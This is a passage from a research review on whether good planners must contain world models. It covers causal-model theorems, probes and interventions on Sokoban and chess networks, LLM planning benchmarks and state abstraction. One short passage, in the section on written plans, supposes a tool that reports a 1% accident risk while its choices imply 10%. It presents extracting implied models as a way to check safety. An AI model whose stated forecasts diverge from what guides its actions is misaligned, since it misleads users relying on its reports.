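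### New conditions instead of new goals

A planner may also have to cope with changes in the world while its goal stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already examined what a planner must know to do that.

Suppose a commuter has noticed that traffic jams and radio traffic reports occur together. If the station plays last week's reports by mistake, she should ignore them. If the council widens the motorway, she should expect fewer jams and fewer reports. If she knows that jams cause reports and not the other way round, she can work out these responses herself when told about the changes in advance. She may not be able to learn which causes which from past mornings alone, since they show only that the two occur together.

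Richens and Everitt consider a planner that learns how conditions have changed and then makes one decision. The possible changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a fixed amount, and any random mixture of such changes. They prove that if the planner makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the probabilities of the variables and which variables cause which. In the proof, the questioner again looks for a switch, this time by mixing two changes in different proportions to find the mixture at which the planner's decision flips. If the planner's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered causal model has a small error, which grows in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small.

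Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to learn how the treatment has changed them. To judge correctly which of them are at high risk, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

This result covers a variable only if it affects the score, either directly or through something the planner observes. If the score is travel time, the noise outside the hospital has no such effect, so a planner could pass every test without knowing about it. In unusual cases, a variable can also affect the score without changing its mean. If roadworks made the journey time on A more variable but left the mean at 36 minutes, a planner that minimised mean time wouldn't have to know about them.

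A more serious limit for a theory of planning is that the decision must not affect the score by changing the world. The commuter's choice of road meets this condition because one car hardly affects the traffic, but a plan to build a new road does not. Richens and Everitt adopted the condition mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that they could remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title suggests that it does so.

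Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues found that handling new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. For example, if jams and reports always appear at the same step, a planner that knows how often each combination follows each action can achieve any goal about them. It needs to know which one causes the other only if somebody interferes with one of them.

### Good regulators

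The idea that good control requires a model is much older than either theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" in 1970. The paper proves much less than the claim people still cite it for, that any competent agent must model its world.

Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the exact state of a system and chooses a response. They called a regulator optimal if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises their proof that the simplest optimal regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. This means that the regulator always gives the same response to a given state, though several states may share a response.

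That is a weak sense of "model". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, not every good regulator as the original paper's title claims. John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) had already made this point in blog posts. Richens and colleagues add that the regulator could respond the same way to every state. A commuter who takes route A every morning whatever the traffic would then count as a model of the traffic, provided no other habit made her arrival more predictable. Predictability is also an odd standard of success, since a heater that kept a bedroom at exactly 45 °C would meet it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

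Virgo and colleagues proved a version that applies to every good regulator, including those that can't see the whole state of the world. They call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it can keep things within acceptable limits indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the world that might accompany it while regulation is working, and treat that list as the regulator's belief about the world. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

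But the belief may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which works just by being there. It has only one internal state, so the observer can assign it only one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and who succeeds because they do. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designing a regulator should start with building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, because a regulator as simple as a doorstop may be enough for the designer's purpose.

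The later theorems avoid this triviality by applying only to systems that succeed at many goals or under many conditions. This excludes a doorstop, which can't hold the door open, close it or leave it ajar on request.

### From policies to written plans

The theorem on many goals covers policies that can base each action on the results of earlier ones. A tool usually delivers a complete plan in advance. A plan with enough branches is such a policy, for example "if you are at home, take A, and if you are anywhere else, go home first". A plan without branches is a list of actions, and in most worlds no fixed list can ensure that the user returns to the starting state after an unexpected result. A tool that produces only such lists would fail many of the goals in the proof even if its forecasts were perfect, so the theorem does not apply to it.

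The argument can still work for lists in simple cases. The commuter gets home every evening whatever happened that morning, so a list that repeats "take A, go home" 50 times does as well as any policy. The tool's choice between the two alternatives then reveals its information about jams, as before. The theorem also applies if someone adds Tallinn's "master" program, which asks the tool for a new action after every step. The tool and the program together form a policy. If they do well on a wide range of goals, the information must come from the tool, because the program only passes on questions and answers.

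The range of goals has to include goals about the outcome in question. A navigation program that can plan a route to any of a million addresses handles many goals, but they all concern journeys. The theorem would imply that the program had information about the hospital noise only if it also did well on goals about noise, such as "make at most ten noisy trips past the hospital in the next fifty". Similarly, a tool for planning city evacuations might be excellent at its job and still not meet this standard for goals about almost anything else.

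Many important plans also violate the assumption that the planner can get from any state to any other. The proof relies on returning to the same situation repeatedly to measure a probability, which is impossible after an irreversible disaster such as a dam burst. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a good planner has information about the chance of such a disaster.

Where the theorem applies, it shows that the planner contains predictive information, but not that the planner uses it, as Richens and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. A vast table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without predicting a next state. Someone would have to run the procedure to turn its entries into predictions. The result therefore strongly supports the middle claim, that a good planner holds predictive information, at least for planners with a wide enough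 range. It doesn't support the strong claim, that a good planner must compute an explicit and complete forecast.

The theorem also doesn't show that a tool can report the predictions its choices imply. Suppose a user asks a tool how likely a plan is to cause an accident, and it answers "about 1%". The part of the system that writes this answer may not have access to the information that guides the system's choices. If the tool's choices when given either-or goals imply a 10% chance, the user has good reason to distrust the report. Richens and colleagues hope that people will use extracted models in this way to check the safety of capable systems.

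Such checks would have to be selective in a large world. The experimental world had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 trials, the questioner can find each switching point in about six questions by repeatedly halving the range of *k*, so checking them all takes about 12,000 questions. A world with a million states and five actions has five trillion transition probabilities, so the user would have to decide in advance which accidents to ask about.

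## What do experiments on trained AI systems show?

Either-or goals let a questioner infer a planner's forecasts from its choices alone. When the planner is a trained neural network, researchers can also record or change any of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. If a network forecasts without a built-in world model, some activations should carry information about the future, and changing them should change its choices.

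### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by model-free learning for 250 million moves on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers included no part that predicts the next state. Yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute, and networks of this design had outperformed MuZero, a program that searches with a learned world model.

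That behaviour suggests planning but could have another cause. Bush and colleagues therefore required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for plans made up of two facts about each square of the grid: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each fact can be up, down, left, right or never, and nobody can know the true values until the game is over.

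To find these facts in the activations, the researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that each estimate one fact from a network's activations. Each probe here computes five weighted sums of the 32 activations for one square, one sum for each possible value of the fact, and outputs the value with the largest sum. That requires only 160 weights, too few to work out a route across the board. Similar probes that used the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to turn the board into a route.

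The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, the arrows first follow a shorter route that doesn't work and then switch to a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted what it did later more accurately.

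Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. The network normally takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes.

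| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits to the player's route worked almost every time. The weakest result is for the box's route in the first layer, where the success rate of the comparison edits also varied a good deal between probes. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also moved to the long route after an edit, so the edit seems to have changed the whole plan, not just the next move.

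Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a Sokoban network computes routes. The network has a group of activations for each direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The weights that link these activations encode how each action changes a position, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to form. Model-free learning therefore produced part of the prediction function γ from Nau's textbook framework without anyone programming it.

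These forecasts cover where the player and the boxes will go, which is nearly all that can happen in Sokoban, so the experiments can't show whether a network would also predict events that don't affect its score. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game, Mini PacMan, and in a second type of network that played Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

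### What a probe or an intervention proves

A successful probe proves that the activations contain some information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. For example, a navigation program might store the time of day for its error log, and a probe could find the time even if it never affected the choice of road. A large probe can also compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with probes that read an untrained network or the raw input. A failed probe proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

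An intervention, such as the edits in Sokoban, proves that certain activations affect the choice, but not that they represent what the researchers think they do. Suppose the pattern for "never" made the network treat a square as a wall. The network would still take the long route, but the pattern would describe the current board, not what will happen on it. An intervention can also push activations to values that never occur in ordinary play.

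Probing and intervention each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. In Sokoban, the patterns that redirected the network also predicted its moves when researchers didn't intervene. This makes the wall explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the player never steps onto a wall either. Even when both methods succeed, their results are evidence only about the facts and positions the researchers tested.

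### Chess without search

Chess programs such as Deep Blue choose moves by searching through future positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. The 15 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network to reproduce the estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move once, and a program picks the move with the highest rating.

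The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it did worse, with a rating of 2299. Stockfish rated 2711 in that tournament, using the same time limit as when it produced the training estimates. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish.

The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't simply have looked up stored positions. But it had learned from a program that did look ahead, much as a program can learn to predict the ratings of an overseer who has thought about the consequences. The network's ratings explicitly forecast the chance of winning but don't describe how the game would go. We can't tell from its playing strength alone whether it also looks ahead internally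 or combines many rules of thumb about the present position.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead internally. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but they studied the network alone. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because the stronger network seemed most likely to look ahead in those.

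In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter before anyone has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a method known as activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice.
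2. They ran the network on the changed board and recorded its activations.
3. They ran it again on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the changed board.

The researchers replaced the activations for each square in each layer. In layer 10 of 15, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square they had changed on the board, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

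They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. They cut it by setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as lowering a 50% probability to 18%. A probe identified the player's second move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

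These results come from puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected to make look-ahead likely, and the analysis followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

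### Correct forecasts that lose to habit

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", keeping only those in which the network could find the rest of the solution once given the first move.

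The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes identified the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interventions on future squares had similar but smaller effects. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they altered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, but the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

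Leela's developers train the network to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move 99% of the time, so the wrong moves don't come from a badly chosen training goal. The preference for safety presumably suits most games, and the network applies it even where its own look-ahead has found a better move.

The network also has a second output, which rates positions instead of choosing moves. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Similarly, in the rats given amphetamine, only one of the two responses (pressing the lever and collecting the food) reflected the outcome.

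A newer Leela network has missed an even simpler win. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network putting too much weight on defence. They also found that it evaluates candidate moves along largely separate pathways, which is how one would expect it to compare plans.

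These failures weaken one possible argument for the safety of tools. Even if researchers found a correct forecast of some harm inside a planner, its plan might not account for it. Reading the forecast would still help, because a person could then reject the plan.

### Can language models predict what their plans will do?

Researchers can detect the chess networks' forecasts only with probes, but a language model can produce its forecasts in words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. But language models write many other kinds of plan, and researchers can prompt the same models to predict what an action will do.

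Zhu points out that ordinary text describes both what people did and what happened as a result. Learning to continue such text trains a model to choose actions and to predict their effects, though not necessarily equally well.

Most tests of these skills use small artificial worlds described in PDDL, a formal language for specifying each action's preconditions and effects. The model receives a description in English, and a program checks its answers against the PDDL description.

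Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested models on eight such worlds in *ActionReasoningBench*. They thought a model that didn't understand the effects of actions was unlikely to write coherent plans, which is close to the assumption Karnofsky and his critics shared. Their test couldn't confirm this, because the models had to predict what would be true after up to 19 actions but didn't have to write any plans. On average, the models correctly answered 62% of questions about the effects of an action and 59% of questions about which actions were possible.

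The models of 2024 did worst on the indirect effects of actions. In a world of blocks, for example, a block might count as "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. If someone puts block B on block A, the model has to work out that A is no longer clear, and therefore no longer stable. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, answered none of the questions with indirect effects correctly, and the reasoning model o1-preview answered 18%. These scores are out of date, but they show that a model can have much more trouble with indirect effects than with direct ones.

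*ACPBench* (2024) covers similar ground with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A harder version published in 2025 requires open-ended answers and has eight types of question, with 130 of each. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used it to ask whether planning is one ability or several. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, both with and without written reasoning. Six of the eight types fell into two clear groups:

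| Question | Ability it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | Following individual steps |
| What will be true after this action? | Following individual steps |
| Does this plan work? | Following individual steps |
| Can this condition ever come about? | Surveying all possible plans |
| Can this action ever become possible? | Surveying all possible plans |
| What must happen in every successful plan? | Surveying all possible plans |

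In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

*P*(correct) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ depends on the first ability and *P*₂ on the second. If *P*₁ is 90% and *P*₂ is 30%, the model answers correctly 27% of the time. Raising *P*₁ to 99% would raise that to only about 30%, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. Even a scratchpad for listing visited states and dead ends gave no overall improvement over ordinary step-by-step reasoning in seven of the eight models that could use it properly.

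The case for two abilities is suggestive but not overwhelming, since the model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of unseen results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model with one. The benchmark also doesn't test complete plans. Its closest task is choosing the next action towards a goal, which Huang and colleagues found draws on both abilities. Predicting the effects of a step and choosing the next one therefore tend to improve together, but only up to a point, because choosing well can also depend on what comes later.

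Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgments were right only 50% of the time. As with Leela, some of the information in the activations seems not to reach the output. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact task.

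### Valid plans and impossible goals

Some recent models write valid plans almost every time on standard tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports scores on four sets of problems from PlanBench, a widely used collection. Without help, Gemini-3-flash solved an average of 97% of the problems, GPT-5-mini 77% and Gemini-2.5-flash 75%.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an October 2026 test. Four language models attempted 50 tasks in five artificial worlds, two of them new. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model well behind the strongest of 2026. In one version of the test, a model had to write the complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted step by step and could inspect the state of the world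 at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt.

The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the plan in advance and only 40% when it acted step by step. The gap is surprising because an agent that acts step by step could still read the task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. It also had enough turns to check the state before every action. For example, when a task's shortest plan has ten steps, the agent has 30 turns and needs only 25 to read the task, check before each step, act and finish.

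The agents changed the world much more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures came from trying an action that wasn't possible at that point. An agent that doesn't inspect the world has to keep track of it by predicting the effect of each action, so feedback lets an agent predict less only if the agent uses it.

Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models identified these as unsolvable in fewer than 10% of attempts, though they almost never gave up on a solvable task. To recognise that a goal is impossible, a planner has to rule out every plan, and this ability didn't improve with model size in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But a model could reject its own plan just by following it to the end and seeing that it fails. If it submits a failing plan, it must have made no forecast, made a wrong one or failed to use the one it made.

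A model can write good plans for most solvable problems in a test without reliably predicting whether a given plan will work. A user who gets a confident plan from such a model can't infer that the goal is achievable.

### Simulating before choosing

If forecasts inside the network are unreliable, making the planner simulate each option before choosing might help. Chess is well suited to testing this because a program can calculate the position after any move exactly. Ruoss and colleagues tested two chess programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela, in three ways. In the first, the network chose a move directly. In the second, it rated the position after each legal move, and the choice depended on those ratings. In the third, it guided a search of 400 simulations, each of which followed a line of play to a new position and rated it.

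| Program | Choosing directly | Rating the next positions | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tournament rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, tournament rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Looking one move ahead helps both programs, and searching further helps a lot more. Leela is 566 points stronger with a search than when it chooses moves directly, which means the searching version should score about 96% against the other. The search requires running the network hundreds of times for each move instead of once.

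Language models usually have to simulate the world themselves, and errors in their simulations can make them reject a good plan or keep a bad one. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will predict all the steps of a ten-step plan correctly about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to about 90%.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared asking for a plan directly with several more elaborate methods. One of them, Tree of Thoughts, in which the model generates several possible next steps, judges them and searches among them, used more than ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as asking directly. Other methods did at least as well with fewer tokens. Simpler prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised success by up to 20 percentage points for three of the four models, but none of these gains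 remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more complex methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as asking directly, with no clear gain.

Exact simulation can help language models too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes a pipeline in which the language model translates the problem into PDDL, and a conventional planning program can then calculate each action's effects and search for a plan.

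| Model | Average score without help | Average score with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini-3-flash | About 97% | About 97% |

Another recent model, GPT-5.4, also improved greatly with the pipeline, solving every problem in three of the four sets and more than 90% in the other. Newer models can therefore still gain from explicit simulation, but a model that already solves nearly every problem has little room to improve. Gemini-3-flash may also have worked through the steps in its own reasoning, in which case its score without the pipeline doesn't measure how well it plans without simulation.

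The pipeline also changes two things at once, replacing the model's guesses about effects with exact calculations and its search with a better one. As the Rubik's Cube example showed, either change could account for a large improvement. The comparison shows that explicit forecasting combined with search can produce better plans, but not how much the forecasting contributes.

### Forecasting, recall or both

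Trained systems may plan well because they predict outcomes internally, or because they recall plans that worked in similar situations. They could also do both, recalling plans when a situation is familiar and predicting outcomes when it is new.

Simple recall doesn't easily explain the evidence from games. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved thousands of puzzles whose starting positions were not in its training data. Bush and colleagues found examples in which a Sokoban network's internal plan adapted to levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. But a network can apply a flexible rule of thumb to a new position, so success with new positions doesn't prove that it predicts outcomes. The interventions are better evidence because they show that information about future moves affects the present choice.

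Researchers can test how language models plan by changing the words in a problem but not its structure. For example, they might give the action "pick up the block" a name that has nothing to do with blocks. A model that works out the effects of actions from their descriptions should do equally well on the reworded problem, while one that recalls familiar plans by their wording should do worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount that earlier models did much worse on such problems, which suggests that they relied heavily on familiar words.

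Gemini-3-flash seems to have overcome this weakness. Two of the four problem sets on which it averaged 97% are disguised, and its scores differed little between sets, so recall of familiar wording can't explain its performance. However, PlanBench has been public for years, so the model's training data may have included the disguised problems or discussions of them. A disguise invented after training would be a better test.

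The evidence from chess favours a mixture of look-ahead and methods that don't require it. The network's look-ahead depends on the position, and Jenner and colleagues had to discard most of their puzzles because a weaker network could solve them too. But the forgotten puzzles count against the idea that a planner turns to forecasting when a situation is new. In these unusual positions, the usual preference for safe moves is wrong, and the network still follows it after finding the better move.

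The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house gave up his usual plan because the fire didn't respond as he expected. Leela's network has no reliable check of this kind when it chooses a move by itself, but a search provides one by working out what would follow from each move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough, although the network's bias toward safe moves makes the search take longer.

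## Which outcomes can a planner ignore and still rank plans correctly?

A planner can ignore an outcome and still rank plans correctly if the outcome adds the same amount to every plan's score, if the score doesn't depend on it even indirectly, or if it changes the scores by less than the gap between the plans. Every planner leaves out nearly everything that will happen. A chess engine, for example, predicts where the pieces will stand after each move but not how long the opponent will think, and leaving that out doesn't make its ranking of moves worse. "Correctly" here means according to the planner's own score, so an outcome it can ignore can still hurt people.

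### The two roads again

Suppose the commuter's score counts money as well as time, with each pound worth two minutes, and both roads charge a £3 toll. The toll raises A's score from 36 minutes to 42 and B's from 40 to 46. A is still better by four minutes, so a planner can leave out the toll without any information about its size. But the toll cancels only among plans that include it. If the commuter can also work from home, which scores 40 minutes, a planner that omits the toll will wrongly choose A, because it scores A at 36 minutes instead of 42.

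An outcome can also be the same under both plans and still matter. Suppose that, whichever road she takes, the commuter has to walk for ten minutes from the car park to the platform. The walk cancels if she wants the lowest mean time. If she wants to catch the train that leaves in 45 minutes, it doesn't:

| | Route A, clear day (80%) | Route A, jammed day (20%) | Route B | Better road for the train |
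|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the walk | 30 min | 60 min | 40 min | B (100% against 80%) |
| With the walk | 40 min | 70 min | 50 min | A (80% against 0%) |

The walk reverses the ranking because it reduces the chance of catching the train by road B to zero and leaves the chance by road A unchanged, rather than shifting both by the same amount.

A planner can also ignore outcomes that differ between the roads but don't affect the score. If a commuter cares only about time, the noise outside the hospital on A and the view of a lake on B don't change the ranking unless they affect the time indirectly. For example, if patients complain about the noise and the council closes the road during rush hour, a planner that ignores the noise may get the journey time wrong.

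If an outcome counts and differs between the roads, whether the planner can ignore it depends on its size. A leads by four minutes. If only A has a toll, a £1.50 toll is equivalent to three extra minutes, which brings A to 39 minutes and leaves it ahead. A £2 toll makes the roads equal, and a £3 toll makes B better. Similarly, a 5% chance of an extra hour on A adds three minutes to its mean time, which the planner can ignore, but a 10% chance adds six, which it can't. An accident that causes a ten-hour delay but happens once in a thousand journeys adds only 0.6 minutes to the mean, so even a capable planner need not model some rare events.

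Small omissions can add up, however. Omitting one three-minute delay would not affect the ranking, but two such delays together put A behind B. Somebody also has to know that the omitted outcomes are small, though an upper limit is enough. Anyone who knows that the toll is below £2 can leave it out without finding out the exact price.

When there are many plans, the gap between the best ones may be tiny. Among the 184,756 routes across the grid of streets, the best two might differ by a second, and almost any omission could swap them, but choosing the slower one would add only about a second. If the planner omits a delay of between 0 and *x* minutes on each route, the route it ranks first is at most *x* minutes slower than the true best. This is because the chosen route looked at least as fast as the true best, and its omitted delay is at most *x* minutes. For a long list of plans, it is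 therefore more useful to know how much worse the top choice could be than to know whether the whole ranking is correct.

### Merging situations

Most plans have several steps, so an early omission can affect later choices. Computer scientists study this problem as state abstraction. An abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state *s* an abstract state φ(*s*), and the planner treats all states with the same φ(*s*) as one. For example, an abstraction might merge "at the bridge behind a red car" with "at the bridge behind a blue car".

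In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted abstractions, which merge states, by what the merged states must have in common. They summarise the results for five types of abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are problems with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The value of an action is the total reward the planner can expect after taking it.

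| What merged states must share | Is the best policy for the merged world always best in the real one? |
|---|---|
| Each action's reward and its chances of leading to each merged state | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action if the planner acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Merging two states that share the same best action can make a planner rank plans incorrectly, because one state may be better to reach than the other. Suppose two roads lead from home to different junctions, and the best action at either junction is to drive straight on. The north road takes 15 minutes to reach a junction 10 minutes from the office, for a total of 25. The south road takes 10 minutes to reach a junction 30 minutes from the office, for a total of 40. If the planner merges the junctions,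 it might use their average distance from the office, 20 minutes. It would then expect the trip to take 35 minutes by the north road and 30 by the south, and choose the south, even though it would still act correctly at either junction.

Walsh and colleagues give an example in which a planner can ignore much of the state and still find the best action. A program moves around a small grid, and each state also has a colour and a counter with *d* possible values each. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Another raises the counter, always with the same penalty. Neither is worth taking. To calculate the value of every action, the planner has to keep track of the colour as well as its position, because the colour determines the penalty for changing it. To find the best action and its value, it needs only its position. With *d* = 100, each square has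 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. The planner must divide them into 100 groups by colour to value every action, but can treat them all as the same to find the best one. So a planner that only has to find the best plan can ignore how bad a bad option is, as long as it still ranks that option below the best one.

These results require merged states to match exactly, so they are little help if no two situations are quite alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that merging similar states can make a planner's behaviour worse than the best possible, but only by a limited amount. Similarly, the commuter loses at most *x* minutes by ignoring delays of up to *x* minutes.

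### Wrong models that give the right scores

A planner can also use a model that makes false predictions, provided that the errors cancel when it works out the score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact. They start from a standard calculation that looks one step ahead. For a state *s*, it finds the average of

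*r*(*s*, *a*) + *d* × *v*(*s*′)

over the actions *a* that a policy might take and the next states *s*′ that the model predicts. Here *r* and *d* are the reward and the discount, as in Q-learning, and *v* is a function that scores the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they always produce the same average. They don't have to predict the same next states.

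Compare three models of route A. The first is correct. Each column after the first gives the result for a different function *v*.

| Model of route A | Mean time | Chance of arriving within 45 minutes | Chance of arriving within 55 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (80%) or 60 minutes (20%) | 36 min | 80% | 80% |
| Always 36 minutes | 36 min | 100% | 100% |
| 32.5 minutes (80%) or 50 minutes (20%) | 36 min | 80% | 100% |

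A commuter who cares only about mean time can use the second model without making a worse choice. If she sometimes has a train to catch in 45 minutes, she needs the first or third model. If she sometimes has 55 minutes to catch it, the third model isn't enough either.

Grimm and colleagues prove that each policy or function we add can shrink the set of adequate models but never enlarge it, and that with enough of them only the perfect model is left. They also show how fast the set can shrink. A model of a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. If the model must give correct results for ten independent functions, under policies that between them try every action in every state, at most 1,000 of those numbers remain free, and with 20 independent functions none do.

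A model that can ignore irrelevant details has more capacity for the rest. Grimm and colleagues trained some models for value equivalence and others of the same size to predict the next state, then compared them on tasks that included navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, often by a wide margin when they had to be small.

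The best-known program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. It converts the current position into a list of numbers and computes a new list for each move it considers. From each list it predicts the next reward, how well the game will turn out and which move its own search would favour. Training corrects these predictions but does not require the numbers to show where the pieces are. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that MuZero does better than similar programs because its training covers many policies and many functions, though they acknowledge that this reading ignores many details.

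In *Proper Value Equivalence*, the same group (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct value for each policy. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on its model's error by this standard. A change to MuZero based on this idea also improved its play on Atari games by a small but significant amount.

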